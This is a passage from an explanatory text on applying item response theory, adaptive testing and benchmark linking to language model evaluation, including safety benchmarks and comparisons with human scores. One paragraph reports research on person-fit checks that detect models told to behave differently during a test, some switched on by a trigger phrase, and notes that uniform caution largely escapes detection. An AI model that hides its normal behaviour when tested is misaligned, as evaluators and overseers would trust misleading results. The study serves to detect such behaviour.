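where the sums run over all items and u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Items with high discrimination therefore count for more. Perhaps surprisingly, harder items don't. If two models answer the same items, and each solves one that the other misses, the difficulty of those two items makes no difference to the comparison. Difficulty matters when models answer different items.

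### Information near the ceiling

How precisely an item measures ability depends on two things. A small rise in ability changes P at a rate of aP(1 − P), the slope of the curve. A single right-or-wrong answer also varies by chance, with a variance of P(1 − P). Dividing the square of the slope by the variance gives the item's information:

I = a²P(1 − P).

The information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of θ is 1 divided by the square root of the total. This table applies the formula to a test of 100 items with a = 1.5 and b = 0:

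| Ability | Expected score | Information per item | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 98.9 | 0.024 | 0.64 |
| 3.5 | 99.5 | 0.012 | 0.93 |

An extra half-unit of ability raises the expected score on these items by 18 percentage points for a model in the middle of the scale, but by only 0.6 points for a model at θ = 3. To separate models at θ = 3 and θ = 3.5 by the usual 1.96 standard errors, an evaluator would need about 1,900 of these items, or 57 items with a difficulty of 3.25.

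IRT can't recover information about ability that an easy test doesn't capture. When all items have the same a and b, the estimate of θ is just the percentage score on a stretched scale, and its error is stretched too. The model at θ = 3 would solve all 100 items about one time in three. No finite θ fits a perfect score best, so the software has to rely on an assumption about how abilities are usually distributed. Errors in the answer key also change the estimate a lot. A flawless model gets an estimate of 3.06 if the key has one wrong answer and 2.59 if it has two.

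### Choosing items for each model

Items give the most information when their difficulty is close to the model's ability, so it makes sense to give different models different items. Computerised exams do this with an adaptive test:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of ability, usually the average.
2. Choose the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
3. Give the item and score the answer.
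4. Update the estimate.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

Suppose every item has a = 1.5, and the evaluator starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A model solves an item of difficulty 0, which raises its estimated ability to 0.49. It solves the next item, of difficulty 0.49, and the estimate rises to 0.87. It then misses an item of difficulty 0.87, and the estimate falls to 0.57.

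In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this method to six benchmarks. They calibrated the items on 102 models, then tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six other models from across training. On MMLU, the adaptive test gave steadier results than a random selection of fifty times as many items, and it better predicted rankings on a related benchmark.

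Part of the gain came from the scoring. With ten random items and ordinary percentage scores, the predicted ranks were off by an average of 20.0 places. Scoring random items with IRT reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the adaptive test was only slightly better (8.3 places against 9.1). Adaptive selection did more to reduce the fluctuation from one saved version to the next, cutting it by more than half even with 500 items.

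The number of items needed also varied. Hofmann and colleagues stopped one test when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in the model's training and more than 80 midway through.

### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. "Ability" here means a tendency to give responses that score well on the benchmark, such as refusing a harmful request. For three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items (97 to 99% fewer than the full benchmark) ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

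Ten random items would save just as much as ten adaptively chosen ones, but the adaptive items predicted the full score with 18 to 34% less error. If error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, an evaluator could get the same improvement by using 15 to 23 random items. With 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. That may be because a random sample resembles the whole benchmark, while an adaptive test concentrates on the items that best separate stronger models from weaker ones. Adaptive testing is most useful when each item is slow or expensive to run, such as an agent task that takes hours, and much less useful when another 40 questions cost a few cents.

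IRT can also show when a model's answers don't fit its estimated ability. Examiners look for candidates who miss easy questions and solve hard ones, because the pattern may indicate cheating. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this kind of check, called a person-fit check, on models told to be extremely cautious during a test, to imitate a model that hides its normal behaviour. They set the check so that it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. It caught 90% of runs where the model was cautious about only one category of harm, and 97% of runs where a trigger phrase switched the caution on.

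When the model was cautious throughout, the check caught only 35% of runs, because the answers looked like those of a safer model. Comparing the result with an earlier ability estimate for the same model caught 84% of these runs, but a newly released model has no earlier estimate. A model trained to hide its behaviour might also be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

### When the bank has no hard items

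An adaptive test can only choose from the items it has. If every item has discrimination a = 1.5 and a difficulty of 0 or less, any selection rule will get at most 0.024 units of information per item for a model at θ = 3.

Hofmann and colleagues found that one model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, levelled off in the last 30% of its training, while its ability estimate from an adaptive test kept rising. They describe this as delaying saturation, which was possible because HellaSwag still contained items that were hard for a 7-billion-parameter model. Most older benchmarks don't have a similar supply of hard items for the strongest current models.

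*Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 11 popular benchmarks and found items with difficulties as low as 1.0 being used to test models with abilities above 3.0. With a = 1.5, such an item would give about 0.10 units of information about a model at θ = 3, so an evaluator would need about 550 of them to get as much information as from 100 well-chosen items. The exact figures are unreliable because the study estimated four properties of each item from the answers of only 12 models.

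Near the ceiling, the selection rule can favour poor items. For a model with ability θ = 3, an item with difficulty b = 0 gives 0.001 units of information if its discrimination a is 3, but 0.037 if a is 0.5. Strong models almost never miss the high-discrimination item, so it no longer separates them, but they still sometimes miss the other one. Some items have low discrimination because they are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so evaluators should check by hand the items that an adaptive test gives to the strongest models.

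### How PISA and NAEP measure populations

PISA and NAEP can keep each pupil's test short because they report on countries, states and groups of pupils, and don't need a precise score for each individual. Pupils take different short tests that together cover the whole framework, a design called matrix sampling. Each pupil's result is imprecise, but the errors largely average out over thousands of pupils.

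Jewsbury (2026), in *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments*, works out how far this can go. If N people each answer k items, the standard error of the group's average ability is approximately

√((σ² + e²/k)/N),

where σ² is the variance of ability in the population and e² is the error variance of a single item. In Jewsbury's main simulation, σ² is 1 and e² is about 2.55. A thousand people with one item each give a standard error of 0.060, while a hundred people with 40 items each give 0.103, although the second design collects four times as many answers. Extra items reduce only the second term, so even a perfect measurement of a hundred people would leave an error of 0.1.

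The result also holds for real answers. Jewsbury repeatedly drew small samples from a NAEP mathematics test of 9,542 pupils. Even with one item per pupil, the estimated group averages were off by at most 0.01 on average. But the calculation treats every item's difficulty as known, and Jewsbury had calibrated the items on all the pupils' answers.

Averages are not enough for a survey that also reports how many pupils reach each level. Suppose abilities have a standard deviation of 1, so that 2.3% of pupils are above θ = 2, and a short test has a reliability of 0.6. The best single estimate for each pupil is pulled towards the average, because a very high result on a short test is partly luck. These estimates have a standard deviation of 0.77, and only 0.5% of them are above 2.

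Plausible values correct for this. Statisticians calculate the range of abilities consistent with each pupil's answers and background, then draw several values from it at random instead of using one best estimate. A pupil whose best estimate is 0.4 might get 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. Analysts calculate the share above θ = 2 using everyone's first value, then again using everyone's second, and so on, and average the results. The random draws restore the missing spread, and the differences between the results show how uncertain the measurement is. The method relies on a statistical model with many background variables, and Jewsbury warns that small biases in their estimated effects can add up.

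Little of this applies to a law firm choosing between two language models. The firm wants a precise result for each model, and testing a thousand others wouldn't provide it. A model can answer every item without getting tired, so the main reason to give it fewer items is cost. Plausible values would make the firm's comparison worse, because by design they add random variation to each model's result.

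Matrix sampling could still help estimate averages over many test conditions. To estimate a model's average score across 500 wordings of its instructions, an evaluator could test each wording on a different small set of items instead of running the whole benchmark 500 times.

### One ability or several

The two-parameter model implies that if model A has a higher θ than model B, A has a better chance of answering each item correctly. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, using the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. A version of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini solved 3,253 items and a larger DeepSeek model solved 3,239, yet exactly one of the two was right on 2,158 items.

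That number of disagreements is weaker evidence against a single ability than it seems, because two models that failed independently on equally hard items would disagree on about 2,800 of them. The pattern of disagreement is better evidence. A single ability can't explain why Phi scored higher than DeepSeek on questions about the order of adjectives (92.0% vs. 56.0%) but lower on geometric shapes (21.6% vs. 55.6%).

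Luo and colleagues then let each model have its own strengths and weaknesses by placing models and items on a map where a shorter distance means a better chance of success. In a sample of 100 models, this raised the typical probability assigned to withheld results from about 70.2% to 71.7%, after they had allowed for the task and the correct answer. The improvement appeared in all ten repeated tests but was modest. A single ability score may therefore be good enough for a rough ranking, but not for choosing a model for a particular task.

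A single ability estimate works less well when it has to cover several benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues tried this with six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. One model became less truthful during training, but its estimated ability went up because the analysis gave more weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. Within each benchmark, adding as many as four more abilities did not consistently improve the results.

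The safety benchmarks show how misleading a combined score can be. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities and three explained 77%. They call the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, although some of their checks support only two factors. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless ones (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). These opposing scores partly cancel out when the benchmarks are averaged, and a short adaptive test would only estimate the same average with fewer questions.

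*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) estimated 35 mathematical abilities for 41 models, from knowledge of algebra to finding errors in an argument. A language model labelled the abilities that each item requires, and experts checked a tenth of the labels. Nineteen abilities had more than ten items in each of three benchmarks, and for 14 of these, the models ranked similarly on every pair of benchmarks (correlations above 0.5). The ability estimates from one benchmark were also used to predict which items a model would solve on another. Given one item that the model solved and one that it missed, the predictions gave the solved item a higher chance of success 77 to 86% of the time.

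These results don't yet show that the 35 abilities are distinct. A model that is strong at all mathematics will rank high for geometry on every benchmark, even if the geometry estimate adds no information beyond the model's overall ability. To show discriminant validity, geometry estimates from one benchmark would have to agree better with geometry estimates from another than with algebra estimates. Estimates for abilities with fewer than ten items were also weak. A developer could use such a profile to decide what to investigate next, but a low estimate for one ability doesn't establish that the model lacks it.

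### Answers that depend on one another

Adding up the information from separate items assumes that, for a model of known ability, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Items about the same passage break this assumption, and so do items with less obvious similarities. Web of Lies, a task in BIG-Bench Hard, asks whether a person in a short puzzle is telling the truth. Luo and colleagues found one model that got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, and another that did the reverse.

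The simplest explanation is that each language model gave the same answer every time. Their scores of 49% and 51% would then not measure reasoning, but the two-parameter model treats the answers as 250 separate pieces of evidence, so its standard error is small.

Correcting for such habits is harder than finding them. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of the correct answers from the scores, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. In a separate experiment with 17 models, they could score the wording of each option instead of its letter, which gave them a better reference. A similar correction lowered the ranking's correlation with that reference from 0.98 to 0.88. Changing how answers are collected is therefore safer than adjusting the scores afterwards.

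### Too few models, too closely related

Testing programmes calibrate items on thousands of pupils, but an AI evaluator may have only a hundred models. Even if the evaluator knew every model's ability exactly, the estimated difficulty of an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0 would have a standard error of 0.16. For an item with b = 3, which about three of the 100 models would solve, the standard error is 0.42. Difficulty estimates are therefore least certain for the hard items that matter most for leading models.

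Discrimination is even harder to estimate. If the weaker models in a small group all happen to fail an item and the stronger ones all pass it, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the estimate of a grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 most discriminating items according to the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding a prior assumption that extreme values are unlikely raised the figures to 68% and 76%. Adaptive tests are especially vulnerable to overestimates because they select items with high values of a and square those values.

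Running the same model a thousand times reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't create a new test-taker, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. They suggest using the probability that a model gives to the correct option, where available, because 0.55 and 0.95 both count as "right" but indicate very different levels of certainty. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and there is no simple equivalent for a model that reasons before answering.

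Large public leaderboards seem to offer enough models. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) used results from 2,211 of them. A standard IRT program failed on four of the six benchmarks, but the paper's method handled all six and ran at least 41 times as fast as the quickest alternative. However, many entries on such leaderboards are modified copies of the same few originals and tend to share their mistakes, so they aren't independent. Hofmann and colleagues left out modified and merged models for this reason.

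### Calibration in a new setting

An evaluator who takes item properties from an earlier study assumes that they still apply. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested this assumption by calibrating translations of the same items separately in each language. The study used just over 100 models, a set of school mathematics problems in 11 languages and a version of MMLU in seven.

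Item difficulty carried over moderately well between languages, but discrimination carried over poorly. When the mathematics items were ranked in each language, agreement between the rankings was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, where 1 means identical rankings. After allowing for some languages being harder overall, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the MMLU items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions.

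This affects which items are worth keeping. Dhar and colleagues chose the most informative half of the MMLU items in one language and used them to rank models in another. The ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the full test when they assumed that all items discriminate equally, and 0.78 when they used the two-parameter model. Choosing items by the share of models that solved them worked as well as assuming equal discrimination. The two-parameter model usually fits better in the setting where it was calibrated, as it did on all eight safety benchmarks, but its estimates of how well each item discriminates may not carry over to another language. The same could be true of a new prompt or harness.

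The evidence so far doesn't show that small item sets remain accurate for models stronger than any in the calibration, which is the most important new setting for leading models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues evaluated their short tests on models they had set aside at random, so the calibration included models just as strong. They warn that the same items may not stay informative for future models. Dhar and colleagues used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. To test this directly, researchers could calibrate the items on older models, choose a short test, and check how well it predicts the newest models' answers to all the other items.

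Adaptive tests are likely to have trouble measuring a new model that is stronger than the calibration models. Hofmann and colleagues explain that items no calibration model solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. As with pilot items that every model fails, the data can't show whether such an item is slightly too hard for the models, far too hard, or has a faulty answer key. An adaptive test gives the stronger model these items right away but has no basis for choosing among them, so the model's result depends partly on which ones it happens to get.

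A sensible precaution is to give every new leading model all the items that earlier models failed, plus a random sample of the rest, and then recalibrate the bank. Until then, an ability estimate above the range of the calibration models can show that the new model is stronger, but not by how much. Recalibration also shifts the scale, so a θ of 3 may not represent the same ability before and after.

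## Keeping scores comparable when a test is replaced

When a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, scores on the two can't be compared directly. Suppose last year's best model scored 96% on the old test and this year's best scores 40% on the new one. The newer model is probably better, but the two percentages don't show by how much. Running last year's model on the new test would make those two models comparable. This wouldn't work for a record that goes back many years, because companies withdraw old models, and the oldest would score close to zero on a test written for today's models.

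Test developers repair such breaks by linking the tests, which puts both sets of scores on one scale. Linking requires the tests to share some items or some test-takers.

### Anchor items

PISA and NAEP link their tests by repeating some items from earlier rounds in each new round. The organisers keep these repeated items, called anchor items, secret. If this year's pupils solve the anchors more often than earlier pupils did, this year's pupils are probably better. They also answer the new items, so the organisers can use item response theory to place those on the old scale too.

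The testing conditions also have to stay the same. In 1986 NAEP repeated reading items from an earlier round but rearranged the booklets around them, and average scores fell implausibly far. Researchers later compared both kinds of booklet in an experiment and traced much of the drop to the new arrangement. Changing the prompt or harness could have the same effect on a language model's scores.

The arithmetic of a link is simple. Suppose eight anchors had an average difficulty of 0.4 when an evaluator calibrated them on last year's models. This year's models are stronger, and in their calibration the same eight items average −0.3. The items haven't become easier. Each calibration sets the average ability of its own models to zero, so the zero point has moved up by 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7. The evaluator therefore adds 0.7 to every new score, and a new model with an ability of 0.5 gets 1.2 on the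 old scale. (If the anchors' difficulties are also more or less spread out than before, the size of the unit has changed, and the evaluator has to rescale the new scores first.)

Now suppose two of the eight anchors have leaked into training data and each looks 1.6 units easier than it is. The new average falls by 2 × 1.6/8 = 0.4, to −0.7, and the correction becomes 1.1. Every new model is overrated by 0.4, including any that never saw the leaked items.

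The evaluator can catch this mistake by checking each anchor separately. Six have moved by 0.7 and two by 2.3, so dropping the two outliers restores the right correction of 0.7. This works only while most of the anchors are sound. If all eight had leaked and each looked 0.4 units easier, they would all have moved by 1.1, and the evaluator would add 1.1 with no sign of a problem. This case is plausible because leaks of AI benchmarks often expose the whole test at once.

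Language models improve so quickly that all of this year's models may solve an item that half of last year's models solved, and the item's new difficulty is then impossible to estimate. Good anchors for language models therefore have to come from the hardest items in the old test. In PISA, by contrast, an anchor that suited the last group will usually suit the next, because the average ability of 15-year-olds changes little between rounds.

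Evaluators can give a new test to an old model for as long as somebody still runs the model. School surveys lack this option, because the students who were 15 in 2012 have since grown up.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks in this way, through models that have taken several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

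score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This is the two-parameter model of item response theory with a whole benchmark in place of a single item, so C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b the slope of its S-shaped curve.

Suppose a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 27% on a new one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. The log-odds of these scores are about 2 and −1, so the new benchmark is 3 units harder. A second model, tested only on the new benchmark, scores 73%, which has log-odds of about 1. Its ability is therefore about 4 units above the old benchmark's difficulty, so it would score about 98% there.

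Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three results or fewer, because such models do little to connect the benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a set of common-sense sentence puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

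The method rests on several assumptions:

- One number is enough to describe a model's capability.
- Scores run from 0 to 100%, although guessing raises the floor of a multiple-choice test and wrong answer keys lower the ceiling.
- Results from different sources are comparable, although outside evaluators often used different harnesses.
- Each benchmark counts as one unit of evidence. Splitting a benchmark into two halves would double its influence without adding a single question.

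Ho and colleagues checked how much the results depend on their choices. Anchoring the scale to other benchmarks changed the estimates very little. Across 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Predicted scores typically missed the real ones by about 10 percentage points, which is accurate enough to track years of progress but not to separate two leading models.

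They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to popular tests. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that AI companies report than on others, a gap equal to about a fifth of a year's progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced differences at least that large about 22% of the time, so the gap could be due to chance. But with only nine benchmarks in one group and ten in the other, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

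Checks on rankings can miss errors in the distances between models. Suspect anchors can cause such errors and distort a trend even when the ranking barely changes. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses a similar scale, built from 4,605 benchmark scores, to estimate that AI prices fall by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%, when quality is held constant. Excluding benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998), but it moved the price estimate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of its original size.

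Epoch AI now publishes the index in units that set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, and a model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. Some of these results come from developers, who may publish only the flattering ones, so Epoch adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards. It recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Anyone quoting an ECI score should therefore give the date. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change to the calculation that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

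### An average that changes its tests

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of the tests in its current version. When a test saturates, the company drops it, as it did with GPQA Diamond in September 2026. Version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released the following month, changed most of the index:

| Test | Weight in version 4.3 | Weight in version 5 |
|---|---|---|
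| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA (workflows across business apps) | 5% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 10% | 10% |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 10% | 5% |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and hallucination) | 15% | 15%, with revised questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | 10%, as HLE-Diamond |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 10% | 10%, as a new set of hard questions |
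| GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR | 25% | removed |
| FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science | not included | 30% |

The four tests that stayed the same make up only 35% of version 5. In August, Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 with 63 points, and in October the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58, although the best models had not become worse. The choice of questions can lower a score without any change in the model. For physics, version 5 uses 40 of the 70 questions in the new CritPt, leaving out 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solved the other 30, it would score 84% on the full set.

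Like scores, gaps between models can't be compared directly across versions of a test. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3 and 12 points behind in version 5. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had yet to be publicly released. Artificial Analysis says open-weight models are falling further behind, but the new tests may instead have revealed a gap that already existed.

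Adding a fixed number of points to the new scores, as in the example with the eight anchors, wouldn't make them comparable with the old ones. Going from the lowest to the highest effort setting raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10 points in version 4.3 and by 20 in version 5. The same change raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score by 20 points in version 4.3 and by 29 in version 5. Multiplying by a single factor wouldn't work either, because differences would have to be stretched by a factor of 2 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

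Scores from different versions should therefore not appear on the same trend line. Raschka, who maintains an online gallery of language models, stores scores from the two versions separately and marks a model's version 5 score as unavailable if it has only an older one. The average is still useful within one version because it compares models on the same current tests with public weightings. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track progress over time. The index is meant to put models on one continuous scale.

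The blogger datamager argues that the company's published results for each test could support a linked scale across versions. datamager proposes keeping at least three tests that are too hard for the best models, letting no test count for more than 40% of the measurement, and replacing any test likely to saturate within six months. These rules would leave enough overlap to connect each set of tests to the next.

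### What linking cannot repair

Linking two tests is meaningful only if both measure the same construct, although a linking formula can be calculated for any pair, even a spelling test and a driving test. Test developers can check for a shared construct by calculating the link separately for different groups of test-takers, which should give about the same result. Some AI benchmarks would probably fail this check. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do better than predicted on GeoBench. Linking the two benchmarks using only Claude models would therefore make GeoBench appear harder, relative to SWE-bench Verified, than linking them using only Gemini models.

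An index can also come to measure a different ability over time. If coding tasks gradually replace knowledge quizzes, the index may rise smoothly while shifting from a measure of knowledge to a measure of coding skill. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which makes differences between abilities easier to see.

Errors also accumulate over long chains of links. GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, and OpenAI's o3 would probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, so comparing them requires intermediate models and benchmarks. Suppose each link has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and nine links have a combined standard error of √9 × 0.1 = 0.3. If instead every link is 0.1 too high because each set of anchors has leaked a little, the errors add up to 0.9. Fitting all the benchmarks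 together, as the ECI does, provides several routes between distant models, but this doesn't help if the same bias affects every route.

The link to the newest benchmark is usually the least reliable, because few models score well above zero on a very hard benchmark. Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks.

Linking doesn't give the units a meaning. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 10 ECI points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the shape of the curve relating capability to benchmark scores. On the S-shaped curve, a rise from 90% to 95% on a benchmark counts for almost four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100%, on which the two rises count equally. Both fitted the data about equally well, so we can't tell from the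 scores alone which spacing is right.

This matters for claims that progress is speeding up. On the S-shaped scale, the yearly gain of the best models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units in spring 2024. But when Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated data without acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to look for other evidence.

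Epoch AI makes its units easier to interpret by translating them back into benchmark scores. For example, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a set of practice problems for a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. These figures are some help to a mathematician, but a law firm whose new model is 10 ECI points above its old one still can't tell how many more summaries its lawyers could use without corrections. To find out, it would have to ask the lawyers to grade summaries from both models.

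## Comparing model scores with human scores

Few people know how much capability an ECI point represents, so developers often compare their models with people. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI compared the model's results on the SAT and other exams with the distribution of human scores. Readers who know what it takes a person to pass an exam may misjudge what the model can do. Much of what we learn about a person from an exam depends on which skills tend to go together in people, and those skills may not go together in models.

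### Norm groups and untested skills

Examiners interpret a score by comparing it with the scores of a norm group, a sample of the people the test is for. A mark of 34 out of 40 might be higher than the marks of nine in ten 15-year-olds but only average among first-year mathematics students.

Examiners also rely on correlations between the skills they test and skills they don't. Suppose that in the norm group, reading scores correlate at 0.7 with the ability to follow complicated instructions, and both follow a bell curve. Someone whose reading is 2 standard deviations above average should be about 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 standard deviations above average at following instructions, with a typical error of √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71. This person therefore has about a 97.5% chance of following instructions better than average.

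Applying this calculation to a language model assumes that the correlation of 0.7 also holds among models. Checking that assumption would require testing both skills in many models.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that exam results can falsely certify a model as competent. GPT-4's pass on the American bar exam attracted wide attention. A US judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing court cases that an AI system had made up. Examiners have little reason to test people for this kind of mistake, since few candidates who know enough law to pass would invent a precedent. The case doesn't show that the exam result misled these lawyers.

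### When the same total means different things

The missing condition is measurement invariance. In a definition that William Meredith published in 1993, a test is invariant across groups if

F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ),

where X is the test-taker's answers, F their probability distribution, θ the ability and g the group. In other words, once we know a test-taker's ability, knowing the group doesn't help us predict the answers. The groups may still differ in average ability. For an item marked right or wrong, invariance means that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance of solving it.

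Suppose a mathematics test has six items. The second column of this invented example gives the chance that a person of average ability solves each one:

| Item | Average person's chance | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the time from a picture of a clock | 95% | right | wrong |
| Count the cubes in a drawing | 90% | right | wrong |
| Work out 15% of 80 | 80% | right | right |
| Find an area from a scale drawing | 20% | wrong | wrong |
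| Add up a geometric series | 10% | wrong | right |
| Prove that √2 is irrational | 5% | wrong | right |

A person and a model each score 3 out of 6. A teacher would conclude from the person's score that the person can handle everyday tasks but isn't ready for university mathematics. Both conclusions would be wrong for the model, which missed exactly the three items that have pictures. An average person would produce the human pattern of right and wrong answers about 47% of the time, and the model's pattern about once in 60,000 attempts.

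One strange pattern doesn't prove that the test lacks invariance, because an unusual person could produce it too. Test developers therefore compare many test-takers from each group who have the same total score. If 95 of 100 people with three points read the clock correctly, but only 12 of 40 models with that score do, the clock item works differently for the two groups, which is called differential item functioning. As with anchor items, the check works only if most of the other items work the same way for both groups.

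### The argument that human tests mislead

Sühr and colleagues argue that it is an "ontological error" to read a model's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait, such as intelligence or personality. By this they mean a mistake about what kind of thing the test is measuring. They compare it to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but even a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died, because it has no pulse.

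Their argument is based on how psychologists build a test, starting with a theory of a trait in people, then piloting and revising the items on a sample from a defined population until the answers reflect the trait. The scores can then help predict behaviour in that population. An evaluator who gives the finished test to a model uses the scores without having done the earlier steps for models. The items may not reflect the trait in the same way for models, and models may not have the trait at all.

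Sühr and colleagues illustrate this with a questionnaire on the Big Five, a theory that describes personality along five dimensions. One item asks people whether they are inventive and find clever ways to do things, and it should reflect open-mindedness. The statistical model for such an item is

X = α + λθ + ε,

where X is the answer, α a constant, θ the person's open-mindedness and ε random noise. The loading λ shows how strongly the answer depends on the trait. Full invariance would require all these properties to match between groups, while a weaker form requires only equal loadings.

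In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers (0.60²). In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained about 6%. The item therefore can't measure GPT-4's open-mindedness the way it measures a person's.

This is weaker evidence about language models in general. The human loading comes from differences between people, but the model loading comes from random differences between runs of a single model. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable. They also had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer to them every time. A study of many different models would be a better test, although researchers would first have to decide what counts as a representative sample of models.

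Their criticism of average scores is more convincing. Some studies conclude that a model has a human-like personality because its averages resemble people's. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a questionnaire on extraversion has one item about being outgoing and another about being quiet, with the second scored in reverse. A model that always answers 4 gets 4 on the first and 6 − 4 = 2 on the second, for an average of 3. Its average would resemble an ordinary person's even though it hadn't responded to the content of either item.

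### What shared items can still show

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by making a narrower claim. Marking the answers is enough to show that a model solved more of these 100 equations than a group of people did, whereas claiming that the model is more intelligent requires evidence that the test measures the same trait in both. A correct solution is correct whoever wrote it, so the comparison with a robot's pulse fits personality tests better than algebra.

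Sühr and colleagues accept that such comparisons can give useful information about what models can do, and that benchmarks help researchers rank models, but they object to what people infer from the results. On GPQA Diamond, for example, experts in the relevant fields average about 70%, according to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, and the best model in OpenAI's September results scored 96%. This is good evidence that the model answers such questions correctly more often than those experts, but it doesn't show that the model would be better at running their laboratories.

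Even a narrow comparison of model and human scores requires testing both on the same items under similar conditions and clearly describing the people tested. Romero and colleagues cite a review of human baselines in AI evaluations that found problems such as small or convenience samples, different questions for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty.

Evaluators can also use data from models to test whether an exam score predicts a model's performance at work. The law firm could give thirty models a legal exam and count how often each invents a citation in real work. If models with higher exam scores reliably invent fewer citations, the firm can use the exam to help choose its next model. It would have to check the relationship again as new kinds of model appear.

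### How models answer student assessments

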